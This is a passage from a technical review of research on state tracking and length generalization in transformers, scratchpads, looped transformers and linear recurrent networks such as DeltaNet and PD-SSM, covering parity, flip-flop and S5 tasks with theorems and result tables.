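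The main results show the best network for each language. Yang and colleagues chose the size and learning rate that worked best on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. The failures are more convincing as a result, because this search should have found a network that generalized if one was easy to find. However, a typical training run might do worse than the reported successes. The average over the five networks showed the same division between the two groups, but it still excluded every run that wasn't perfect at the training lengths.

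This may be one reason Liu and colleagues' transformers did worse on brackets than the theory suggests. Their task has a C-RASP program, yet average accuracy on longer inputs was imperfect even when positional encodings were randomly shifted or left out. They averaged over ordinary runs and didn't search for settings that worked well on long inputs. They also trained at a single length, while the later studies used a range of lengths.

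An earlier study by Li and Cotterell (2025) suggested that transformers generalize only on r-trivial languages, the smallest of the classes described above. But Yang and colleagues point out that the study tested only three languages that have a C-RASP program but aren't r-trivial. It also trained networks to classify whole strings, which may be harder to learn than predicting a state at every position.

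### Why shortcuts for each length are not enough

Both building blocks of constant-depth shortcuts fail the first round of the test. In parity, two 1s form a loop, so twice the weight of a 1 must be zero, and so must the weight itself. The same happens in any group, because repeating a symbol enough times always returns to the starting state. In the flip-flop, writing a 1 when the stored value is already 1 changes nothing, so this single symbol is a loop and must have weight zero. The same is true of writing a 2. With these weights at zero, no counter can distinguish the states.

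Transformers fail to generalize on walks along a bounded line for the same reason, since a step into a wall is also a loop. Reaching a wall makes the earlier steps irrelevant, so a program for the walk has to discard them. Brackets with a limited depth also have a bound, but a step beyond it is a permanent error, so the program for brackets never has to discard earlier steps.

| Automaton | Fixed-depth network for each length? | Ordinary C-RASP program? |
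|---|---|---|
| Has a certain symbol occurred yet? | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets up to a fixed depth | Yes | Yes |
| (ab+bbaa)\* | Yes | Yes |
| (ab+aabb)\* | Yes | No |
| Flip-flop | Yes | No |
| Walk on a bounded line | Yes | No |
| Parity | Yes | No |
| S5 task | Only if TC⁰ = NC¹ | No |

The two columns differ because a shortcut can use a different network for each input length T. The table in Liu and colleagues' parity network and the attention scores in their flip-flop network both grow with T, so a preference for simple networks does not favor one that also works at lengths longer than those in training.

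This affects any automaton whose shortcut is a cascade of these parts, since errors in one part can spread to later ones. But some automata that need a flip-flop in the standard decomposition, including those for brackets with a fixed depth, still have a C-RASP program. A network can generalize on these by counting, as long as it doesn't learn the version with the flip-flop.

### Why training tends to miss a general solution for parity

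In some theoretical models of transformers, a single solution computes parity for inputs of all lengths. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built such a transformer by hand, but they found that training didn't reach this solution and that small changes to one of its parameters greatly increased the error. Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable for functions that depend on many input bits at once.

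They measure this dependence by average sensitivity. For a function with a yes-or-no answer, this is how many bits of a random input, on average, would each change the answer if flipped alone.

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity | n |
| Are more than half of the bits 1s? | Proportional to √n |
| The first bit | 1 |

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any one bit always changes the answer. This is difficult for attention because when a head averages over n positions, a single bit changes the result by only about 1/n, and the network has to amplify this difference into the opposite answer. The normalisation step can do this because it divides each vector by its spread, which enlarges differences when the spread is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, either the weights or this amplification must increase as inputs get longer. In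 a network that depends on strong amplification, a small change in the weights can also have a large effect.

To measure the fragility, they move all the weights, apart from the positional encodings, a small distance ρ in a random direction and calculate the average squared change in the output. They call this the sharpness of the solution. For yes-or-no functions with outputs of −1 and 1, their theorem gives the following lower bound for very long inputs and very small ρ:

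sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − (a term that is tiny for wide networks).

For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the average squared error of a network that always outputs 0. So on long enough inputs, even a tiny change to the weights can make the network about as inaccurate as one that ignores its input. For the other functions in the table, sensitivity divided by n approaches zero, so the bound doesn't imply a similar problem.

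A parity solution therefore lies in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent can easily miss. Even if training gets very close to a solution that works at every length, the remaining error in the weights causes failures on long enough inputs.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments support this account. They trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30, with ten random initializations for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed. In 39 successful parity runs at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero. When they trained networks on part of the data for random functions of ten bits, the networks learned less sensitive functions than the true ones.

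*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this idea to the counting shortcut. To compute parity from a count, a feedforward block has to approximate a function that keeps going up and down. The paper argues that this makes the error surface more sharply curved than it is for less sensitive functions.

The sensitivity argument is about very long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin don't calculate the length at which the problem becomes serious. Their theorem covers networks with a single output in which every position can attend to all others, unlike the networks in most experiments described here. The theorem also describes the landscape of solutions, not how training moves through it.

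Sensitivity also doesn't explain all the failures. The flip-flop has low sensitivity because usually only the latest write and the few symbols after it can affect the answer. Sensitivity is also low for (ab+bbaa)\* and (ab+aabb)\*, because almost all random strings are outside both languages and changing one symbol rarely changes that. C-RASP correctly predicts what happens in these cases, but average sensitivity doesn't.

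### What the theory leaves possible

Transformers may still generalize to somewhat longer inputs on automata outside C-RASP. Huang and colleagues show that for tasks outside the class their theorem covers, the complexity of the idealised learner's networks must keep growing. Generalization then fails if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs, but a network trained on 50 symbols might still succeed at 100. They also note that that class may be slightly larger than the set of tasks with programs in the extended language, so a task without a program could in principle generalize. The evidence that this doesn't happen is experimental.

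Both theories apply only to particular kinds of transformers. Yang and colleagues' test assumes no positional encodings, and Huang and colleagues' theorem covers only learned absolute encodings or none. Neither covers attention mechanisms such as TRA and PaTH, which were designed partly to handle the flip-flop. They also don't cover networks that use some form of recurrence or have more layers for longer inputs.

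## Does writing out each intermediate state restore robustness?

Writing out each state can make a transformer robust to unusual and longer inputs, but only if the network uses the states it has written. These written states, called a scratchpad, are a form of chain of thought, the step-by-step text many language models produce before they answer. A scratchpad replaces one large parallel computation with a series of small updates, so the number of passes through the network again grows with the number of symbols.

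### One update at a time

Liu and colleagues placed each state directly after the symbol that leads to it. With E for an even number of 1s so far and O for an odd number, the parity input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes

0 E 1 O 1 E 0 E 1.

At each symbol, the network must output the next state, so the correct outputs here are E, O, E, E and O. Training scores only these outputs, not those at the positions of the states. The training sequence already contains the correct states, so the network can still process all positions in parallel during training.

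At test time, the network has to fill in the states itself. It reads the first symbol and predicts a state, which goes into the sequence before the next symbol. It then predicts the second state, and so on. A wrong prediction stays in the sequence, and later predictions may build on it.

Each prediction needs only the previous state and the current symbol, so the network can use parity's four transitions, as a recurrent network does, instead of counting the 1s.

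### Why a scratchpad alone isn't enough

The original symbols are still in the sequence, so a network can still count the 1s instead of using the written states. Liu and colleagues found that a scratchpad alone didn't improve length generalization. They solved the problem by adding a recency bias, which gives nearby positions more weight by lowering each attention score in proportion to distance (Press and colleagues, 2022).

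If the penalty is 2 points per position and the scores are otherwise equal, the two latest positions get about 98 per cent of the attention, however long the sequence is. In the interleaved format, these positions contain the current symbol and the previous state, which is all the network needs. Without the penalty, they would get only 2.5 per cent at the 40th symbol and 0.8 per cent at the 128th.

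With both changes, transformers trained on 40-symbol strings were as robust as the LSTM. Liu and colleagues report that they handled strings with any share of 1s and had perfect accuracy on both parity and nested brackets at lengths up to 128. For the brackets, each written state records all currently open brackets, which gives 31 possible states. These results are averages over about 25 runs.

Liu and colleagues don't expect recency bias to help without a scratchpad, because parity depends equally on every symbol, including the oldest.

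The interleaved format makes the task unusually easy, though. A language model typically receives the whole problem first and writes its steps afterwards, so the next symbol it needs may be hundreds of positions back, where a strong recency bias would leave it with little attention. The update is as simple as before, but the network also has to find the right symbol.

### What written steps add in theory

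A 12-layer network that writes 1,000 states applies 12,000 layers in sequence. Theorem 4's limit on fixed-depth transformers no longer applies, because it concerns a single pass. For the S5 task with all 120 reorderings as symbols, the feedforward blocks need to represent a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 transitions, regardless of input length.

A fixed-depth transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the non-solvable ones, if it writes out one step per input symbol. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, is one of the papers that established this kind of result. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, summarise the earlier paper's more general theorem that, with polynomially many steps, two layers can compute anything that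 polynomial-size circuits can.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the number of chain-of-thought steps needed for parity must grow in proportion to the number of input bits N if each attention head can read only one position. The result isn't obvious, because the position a head reads can depend on the entire input. For example, a single head can check whether all the bits are 1s by looking for a 0.

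The proof has three steps:

1. Fix some of the input bits so that they capture the attention of the heads. Every vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with N.
2. Fix more bits until every written symbol is determined. This takes at most c × H × L bits per written symbol, for H heads and L layers.
3. If the number of written symbols grows more slowly than N, some bits are still free on long enough inputs, although the answer is already determined. But changing any free bit changes the parity, so this is impossible.

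Suppose c × H × L is 100 and the input has a million bits. A scratchpad of 1,000 symbols would then use up at most 100,000 bits in the second step, leaving most of the input free.

Amiri and colleagues extend this to every set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Either the transformer needs no scratchpad, or the scratchpad must grow in proportion to the input. No set requires an intermediate length, such as √N steps. The sets that need no scratchpad are those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise, including those that a flip-flop recognises. Parity and the S5 task need the growing scratchpad.

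Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The one-layer parity counter, for instance, needs no written steps. Amiri and colleagues argue that the bound still matters in practice because counting solutions are hard to learn for long inputs, as Hahn and Rofin's work on sensitivity suggests. Whether a more realistic transformer could learn a much shorter scratchpad for parity is an open problem.

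Ordinary transformers were also trained on parity at lengths from 1 to 500, with only every k-th state written out. This worked up to about k = 3. A scratchpad can therefore be about a third of the usual length, but it still grows with the input. In principle, a network could handle larger values of k by running an associative scan within each block, since four layers are enough to combine 16 symbols.

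The content of the scratchpad matters as well as its length. Writing dots instead of states also gives a network more positions to compute with, but helped much less, even with far more dots than input symbols. In the hard-attention model, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial in N.

### Learning to find the next instruction

Huang and colleagues study how a transformer learns this search for the next symbol. Their task gives every state a name. A small example, with addition modulo 6, is

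b = a + 2, c = b + 5, d = c + 1,

followed by the starting value a = 3. The network then has to write b = 5, c = 4 and d = 5, one after another. After writing c = 4, it needs two things: the instruction that uses c, which is d = c + 1, and the current value, 4.

The network has one layer and no positional encodings, and each instruction or written value occupies a single position. Attention has to match names, and the feedforward block has to apply the instruction to the value. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn both in stages. Training first updates the feedforward block on problems with one instruction while attention stays uniform, then updates attention on problems with two instructions while the feedforward block stays fixed.

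How well the result works on longer problems depends on how much attention still goes to irrelevant positions. If that share is ε after training, it grows to roughly

Lε / (1 + Lε)

for a problem with L instructions, leaving out constant factors. With ε = 0.0001, only about 1 per cent of the attention is misdirected at L = 100. With ε = 0.01, half of it is.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of instruction. In the first, exactly one instruction leads from any given value to any other, as in addition modulo 6. Attention then becomes very concentrated, and the network handles problems with up to about dᶜ instructions, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If d were 10,000 and c were 1/2, that would be roughly 100 instructions.

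The second kind allows every reordering of the possible values. With five values, this is the same as following one object in the S5 task, and 24 of the 120 reorderings take a given value to the same new value. The network can therefore attend to the wrong instruction and still get the right answer, which weakens the training signal that would correct its attention. The leak ends up small but doesn't shrink further as the vocabulary grows. The proof guarantees success only up to twice the training length.

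Self-training overcomes this limit. The network solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, trains on its own answers, and repeats the process. No name appears twice in a problem, so the size of the vocabulary sets a maximum length, and Huang and colleagues prove that self-training eventually reaches it. Theirs is also the first proof that gradient descent can train a transformer to perform a non-solvable task by writing out steps.

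The experiments used one-layer networks with two heads, trained on five instructions. An answer counted as correct only if the network wrote every value correctly by itself.

| Task | Training lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 6 | 5 | Nearly perfect up to 160 |
| One object among five | 5 | Limited to a small multiple of 5 |
| One object among five, with self-training | 5, 10, 20, 40 | Nearly perfect up to 160 |

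The experiments support the predicted difference, but lucky matches probably don't explain all of it, because they are almost equally likely in both tasks. A randomly chosen instruction gives the right next value one time in five for the reorderings and one time in six for addition modulo 6. Huang and colleagues also find that for reorderings, the feedforward block responds much more strongly to the correct instruction than to the current value. This makes it harder to balance attention between the two and may matter more in small experiments.

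The named states also remove much of the difficulty. Attention still went to the right instructions after they were shuffled, because it followed the names. A plain string such as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 has no names to match, so a network must keep track of its place in some other way.

### What a trained network does with its scratchpad

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* examines networks modelled on GPT-2 that received all the symbols first and then wrote the states. The three tasks, each with 60 states, were addition modulo 60, the A5 task, and a solvable task in which order matters. The networks learned all three almost perfectly, even on sequences with 100 times as many symbols as the network had layers.

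Transformers that wrote out each state also stayed perfectly accurate when the input statistics changed. The researchers divided each task's symbols into groups, trained on sequences that each used only one group, and tested on sequences that mixed them. An LSTM failed this test, a rare exception to the robustness of LSTMs in this research. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the transformers read their previous states as tokens and the LSTM did not.

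Activation patching showed that most of the computation happens in the feedforward blocks. Attention brings the next symbol to the position of the latest state, and the last few feedforward blocks compute the new state. The last of these contributes 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score.

With 60 symbols and 60 states, there are 3,600 possible pairs, 60 of which lead to each new state. The researchers checked which pairs activated each neuron most strongly and could assign 90 per cent of the neurons in the last block to a particular state. The criterion was loose, since a neuron qualified if 12 of its top 60 pairs led to that state, compared with one expected by chance. For about 15 per cent of the neurons, all 60 top pairs led to the same state.

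Comparing whole sets of active neurons gives better evidence. Inputs that led to the same state activated almost identical sets, while inputs that led to different states activated sets with almost nothing in common. So the network seems to store the automaton's transition table and look up one entry at each step.

The researchers then trained networks on scratchpads with some states missing. Probes at the latest written position could read the next three states, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the first of these states also removed the one after it. The network was therefore still updating step by step, but it did up to three updates in one pass, much like the parity networks that worked with every third state.

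An error in the scratchpad's most recent state reduced accuracy on the next state to 1.7 per cent, while errors in earlier states did almost no harm because the network barely used them. A faithful simulation should also get the next state wrong after an error in the most recent one, because in these tasks applying the right symbol to the wrong state always gives a wrong result.

Training on scratchpads with such errors raised this figure to 89.6 per cent. The network apparently learned to look back at the position just before the wrong state, where it had already computed the correct state internally. This protects against inserted errors but probably helps less with the network's own mistakes, because the internal computation would then be wrong too.

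Longer inputs remained a problem. After training on sequences of up to 20 symbols, the LSTM was perfect at every length tested, but the transformer was not:

| Symbols | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences entirely correct | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |

This drop is far too steep to be explained by a few more steps at the same error rate. At the rate seen at length 20, nearly 99 per cent of 25-symbol sequences would have been correct. The networks had no positional encodings in this test, so a likely cause is that they could no longer find the right symbol. If so, the stored transition table would be of little use on longer inputs. The learned algorithm, which *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* calls robust, is robust only at familiar lengths.

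### Slower answers and accumulating errors

A scratchpad loses the speed advantage of shortcuts. The associative scan needs 10 layers for 1,000 symbols, while a scratchpad needs 1,000 passes through the whole network. Training still runs in parallel, so the scratchpad is slower mainly when the trained model is used.

Small error rates also add up. If each step fails independently with probability p, all T steps succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

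| Errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The effect of an error depends on the automaton. In the flip-flop, an error lasts only until the next write. If one symbol in ten is a write, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 leaves the final state right about 99 per cent of the time, however long the input is. In parity, an error lasts until a second one cancels it, so at the same error rate the final state after 1,000 steps is right only 57 per cent of the time, little better than a guess. In the S5 task, a later error is much less likely to cancel the first.

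Two recent methods are designed to keep the step-by-step updates without the long written record by moving the recurrence from the text into the network. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) feeds information about the state back into the model without lengthening its context. On parity and on a task with several changing variables, it generalized better than ordinary chain of thought to sequences of up to 100 updates. *PAR* (2026) replaces the written steps with repeated internal computation. This is less transparent, but researchers can decode the intermediate answer from each repetition.

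## Does adding recurrence to the architecture restore robustness?

Recurrence can make a network robust on longer inputs, depending on what the network repeats. Transformers that repeat the same layers more often on longer inputs generalize well on parity and similar automata, but they failed on the S5 task in a 2026 test. Linear recurrent networks update a stored state with one matrix per symbol. With flexible enough matrices, they can simulate every finite automaton and still train in parallel, though they are somewhat worse than transformers at looking things up in their input.

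### Why a state runs out of layers

Mozer and colleagues argue that step-by-step updates push a transformer's state into higher and higher layers until none remain. Even before the layers run out, the lower layers at later positions can't use a state that exists only higher up. They illustrate this with a 2025 conversation about Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. They attribute the error to the middle layers having interpreted "bank" as a river bank, while the lower layers processing the next question had only the ambiguous word. They add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

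A transformer can simulate an automaton without recurrence by using an associative scan, which needs only about log₂ T layers for an input of length T. Mozer and colleagues accept this, but object that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A fixed number of layers also limits how long an input the scan can handle.

The scan also requires the combined effect of many updates to stay compact. This is always true for a finite automaton but not necessarily for an arbitrary update rule. The depth argument is therefore stronger for open-ended states, such as the situation in a long conversation, than for automata.

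### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which makes it equivalent to a deeper transformer whose layers share weights. With a fixed number of repetitions, the state still moves up through the layers until it reaches the last one. Mozer and colleagues therefore argue that looping alone doesn't permit indefinite state tracking. The number of repetitions has to grow with the input length T, in proportion to log T for a scan or to T for step-by-step updates.

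*Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023) introduces RegularGPT, a looped transformer built around the scan. In its basic version, each position can attend only to itself and the one earlier position that the scan needs in that round. Every round uses the same weights. An input of 40 symbols takes six rounds, and one of 500 takes nine.

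This design rules out the counting shortcut because each position receives at most two vectors at once. The network instead has to learn how to combine two blocks, and it can reuse that operation on longer inputs.

Chi and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives the best and the average of three runs. "Chunk size" is the number of blocks each round combines.

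| Task | Recurrent network | Transformer | RegularGPT, chunk size 2 | RegularGPT, chunk size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 / 98.9 | 52.3 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88.7 |
| Place on a ring of five | 100 / 100 | 21.7 / 20.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Modular arithmetic | 100 / 100 | 21.9 / 20.3 | 96.4 / 82.6 | 21.2 / 20.5 |

*Percentage accuracy, best run / average.*

RegularGPT also had perfect accuracy on parity when the proportion of 1s was unusual (10 or 90 per cent), both at training lengths and on longer strings. The ordinary transformer scored 77.2 per cent at training lengths when 90 per cent of the bits were 1s, and it was at chance on longer strings whatever the proportion of 1s.

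Some evidence from inside the network suggests that it composes transition maps. When Chi and colleagues plotted the feedforward outputs from all rounds on a 500-symbol input, the points formed two clusters for parity and five for the ring, matching the number of transition maps in each automaton.

Larger chunks need fewer rounds but make each round harder to learn. On the ring, a network must learn 25 cases to combine two blocks and 125 to combine three. On the S5 task, it would have to learn 14,400 and about 1.7 million. Chi and colleagues didn't test that task, and they fixed the attention pattern rather than letting the network learn it. Their results therefore show that a scan with shared weights can be robust on several automata, but not that training would find such a scan.

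Shared weights don't guarantee that extra rounds will work, either. RegularGPT worked with three additional rounds on parity, but Chi and colleagues also trained it on ordinary text, in passages of 512 tokens. A version with chunk size 32 needs two rounds for that length. Two rounds cover at most 32² = 1,024 tokens, so at 2,048 tokens it needed a third, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 32 to 792.

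### One repetition per symbol

In other looped transformers, the number of repetitions equals the input length and attention is unrestricted. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained such networks on parity, copying, addition and other tasks, using inputs with fewer than 20 symbols or digits. The looped networks generalized to longer inputs better than networks trained to predict the next token. One of those next-token networks also shared weights across layers, so weight sharing alone doesn't explain the gain.

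A network of this kind doesn't have to process one symbol per repetition. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses the same schedule to train a single repeated layer on parity, scoring only the answer after n repetitions on an n-bit input. The intermediate repetitions aren't trained to produce partial parities, so the network can divide up the work in other ways.

The S5 task is much harder for these networks. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) trained several standard networks as baselines on 10,000 strings of 1 to 40 reorderings. It counted a string as correct only if the network was right at every position, and averaged the results over five runs.

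| Network | Length 40 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Looped, one repetition per 8 symbols | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Looped, one repetition per symbol | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 99.9 | 85.8 |

*Percentage of strings entirely correct.*

None of the transformers, looped or not, got any string of 100 or more symbols entirely right. If the best looped network had kept the error rate per symbol it had at length 40, at least 38 per cent of its 100-symbol strings would have been correct. So the extra chances for error in longer strings can't explain the failure, and something in the network's computation must have broken down at unfamiliar lengths.

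However, the looped network hadn't fully learned the task at length 40 either, and 10,000 strings is a small training set for a transformer, far smaller than those Liu and colleagues used. The measurements are good evidence that looping doesn't make S5 easy to learn, but weaker evidence about how a looped network would generalize once it had learned the task.

The LSTM's decline also matters, because LSTMs were robust in most earlier experiments. It got 85.8 per cent of the longest strings right, whereas a constant error rate would have given roughly 97 per cent. The published figure is an average, so a few bad runs could account for most of the shortfall. Even so, a recurrent architecture doesn't ensure that training will produce state updates precise enough for 1,000 steps.

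### Recurrence that runs in parallel

An LSTM applies a nonlinear function to its state after every symbol. Two such steps don't generally combine into one step of the same form, so the network has to process the symbols one after another. A linear recurrent network avoids this by using the update

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ can depend on the symbol at position t. Two steps then combine into

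h₂ = (A₂A₁)h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a matrix times the old state plus a vector. The combination is associative, so a scan can compute all T states in about log₂ T rounds. Nonlinear functions act only between layers, not inside the recurrence. Many of these networks go by the name of state-space models, including S4 and the widely used Mamba.

S4 and Mamba carry a state from step to step, but Merrill and colleagues prove that they still can't track five objects with a fixed number of layers unless TC⁰ = NC¹. S4 updates its state with the same matrix for every symbol, so the effect of many steps is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices vary with the input but are diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. Constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product, so these networks have the same limit as transformers.

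Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the order in which permutations are applied nearly always matters. Stacking layers partly compensates for this limitation, as it does in transformers, but not for non-solvable automata.

Merrill and colleagues remove the limit by making the entire matrix depend on the input symbol. A network can then simulate any finite automaton in one layer by using the automaton's transition maps, written as matrices. The scan in that layer takes more rounds as the input grows, so this result is consistent with the limit on fixed-depth networks.

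Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a network needed to get more than 90 per cent of sequences entirely right. One layer was enough at every tested length for the modified network and for an ordinary recurrent network. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, both on A5 and on a solvable task that combined the even reorderings of four objects with a counter modulo 5. On the solvable task, S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer. New networks were trained for each length, so these results do not measure length generalization.

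### Why a minus sign helps

Unrestricted matrices require a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ones that require less and can still track states. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies vectors in one of its special directions. In most linear recurrent networks, the eigenvalues were between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, found that allowing negative eigenvalues helps considerably with state tracking.

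Parity shows why this is a problem. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and each 1 in the input multiplies it by a. If a = 0.5, a string of 1s gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, until the number rounds to zero. If a = 1, the state never changes. But if a = −1, each 1 flips the state between 1 and −1, just as it flips the parity. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is 1, −1, 1, 1, −1.

The network could instead add up the 1s and take the remainder, but it would then have the same difficulties as a transformer's counter.

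Swapping objects needs matrices that mix the numbers in the state. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network from 2021, uses matrices of the same form as those in PaTH attention,

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where k has length 1, and β and k depend on the symbol. The matrix multiplies the part of the state in the direction of k by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so the matrix can only shrink that part or erase it.

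Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2, which allows a factor of −1. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix kkᵀ has rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). So I − 2kkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it swaps two objects by turning the state (x, y) into (y, x). The change adds no computation, and since no factor is larger than 1 in size, the state can't grow without bound when these matrices multiply it repeatedly.

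The networks were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 40 to 256. A score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect.

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
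| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.00 | 0.79 |

*Best of three runs.*

The theory predicts Mamba's weak score on modular arithmetic. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a recurrence with real diagonal matrices can't count modulo 3, even with negative eigenvalues, because repeating one symbol can only make the state settle or alternate between two values. Counting modulo 3 requires a rotation, which combining two DeltaNet-style reflections can produce.

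### Several swaps per symbol

A single DeltaNet matrix can swap two objects, but a reordering that moves all five around in one cycle takes four swaps. The S5 results of Grazzi and colleagues follow this closely:

- When the input contained only swaps and "no change", a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully and generalized to longer sequences. With the original eigenvalues, five layers got only slightly beyond the training length.
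- With reorderings that moved up to three objects, DeltaNet needed five layers and negative eigenvalues to generalize well.
- With all 120 reorderings, no model got any sequence of 30 reorderings entirely right, although the training sequences were longer than that.
- When each reordering took up four tokens instead of one, a five-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 reorderings.

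In the last case, the extra tokens let the network make four updates per reordering. *DeltaProduct* (2025) builds this into the architecture by applying several DeltaNet updates for each token. With n updates, the combined matrix differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most n, so designers can choose n to allow anything from one swap to an unrestricted matrix. The recurrence's computing time rises in proportion to n.

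Four updates are enough for any reordering of five objects, but automata that also overwrite information can be far harder to simulate. For these, the construction by Grazzi and colleagues uses a Krohn–Rhodes cascade with up to 2^|Q| layers, though they conjecture that far fewer would be enough.

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cascade by using matrices with only one nonzero entry per column. Each matrix in its network, PD-SSM, is the product of a matrix P of zeros and ones and a diagonal matrix D of complex numbers. P can represent any transition map directly, because each column stands for a current state and the position of the 1 gives the next state. For the flip-flop, the matrix for "write 1" has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which sends both states to state 1. D can count compactly,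 since a single complex number that turns by a third of a circle at each step counts modulo 3.

The product of two such matrices also has one nonzero entry per column. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices of this kind takes about 100 multiplications, compared with a million for full matrices.

| Matrix | Example | Any N-state automaton in one layer with N state numbers? | Cost of the recurrence for T symbols |
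|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagonal | Mamba | No | TN |
| Identity plus low rank | DeltaNet, DeltaProduct | Not in general; may need more layers | TN² in sequence, T²N with parallel methods |
| Full | SD-SSM | Yes | TN³ |
| One entry per column | PD-SSM | Yes | TN |

*Costs leave out constant factors.*

Terzić and colleagues report that PD-SSM generalized to longer inputs better than a wide range of other state-space models on automaton tasks. They also built a test in which English sentences of varying length describe the transitions. A mixture of transformer layers and PD-SSM layers solved it and generalized to longer sequences, while mixtures with diagonal matrices failed even at the training lengths.

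The sparse matrices complicate training. The network places the single 1 in each column of P by picking the largest of several scores. A small change in the scores usually doesn't alter the choice, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't adjust the scores. Terzić and colleagues therefore approximate the gradient by computing it as if the network had used a softmax.

### Can parity do without negative eigenvalues?

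Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network can solve parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presented a DeltaNet-style network that appears to contradict this theorem. Its eigenvalues are only 0 and 1, yet it recognises whether a string of identical symbols has even length.

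The construction relies on rounding. All numbers are multiples of 1/25, and the network rounds the result of every multiplication. With k = (−3, 4)/5 and β = 1, the matrix has rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25. If the state is (9, 8)/25, the first new number is

16 × 9/25 + 12 × 8/25 = 5.76 + 3.84,

which rounds to 6 + 4 = 10, in units of 1/25. The second is 4.32 + 2.88, which rounds to 4 + 3 = 7. Applying the matrix to (10, 7)/25 in the same way gives (9, 8)/25 again. The state alternates forever, as parity requires.

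In exact arithmetic, this matrix can't alternate, because applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues uses a formula for exact matrix powers, so it doesn't cover rounding within each step. Each result is therefore correct under its own assumptions about arithmetic.

The paper also describes an exception that needs no rounding. Two different symbols can have matrices whose eigenvalues are all 1 but whose product is a rotation by 60 degrees. A network can use these matrices to check whether a string consists of an even number of copies of "ab". This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers repetitions of a single symbol. But DeltaNet's formula can't produce these matrices.

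Rounding could matter in practice, since in the same paper trained networks with non-negative eigenvalues also generalized on counting tasks. No one has established that they did so by exploiting rounding, and the construction depends on very particular numbers. Negative eigenvalues are still the simpler way to compute parity.

The same paper settles much of what Gated DeltaNet can do. This version of DeltaNet, now a common choice for language models, stores a matrix S and updates it by

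Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ,

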